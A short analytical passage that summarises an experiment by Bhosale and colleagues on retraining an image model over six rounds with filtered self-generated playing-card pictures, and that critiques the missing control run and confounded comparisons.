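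Bhosale and colleagues got the opposite trend by keeping the original data. They started with 90,000 pictures of playing cards and trained a model with their smoothness penalty. In each round, they generated 15,000 pictures, added only those that followed the card rules to the training set, and trained a new model from scratch. The share of invalid pictures fell from 7.98% in the first round to 1.07% in the sixth.

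The experiment has no comparison run without the penalty, so the penalty's contribution is unknown. The training set also grew in every round, and more training data reduced errors in the paper's other experiments. The rule checker also supplied information by rejecting invalid pictures almost perfectly, whereas filtering by trajectory variance lets some through and discards some valid ones. The two experiments differ in both the filter and the use of real data, and either difference could explain why errors accumulated in one and declined in the other.
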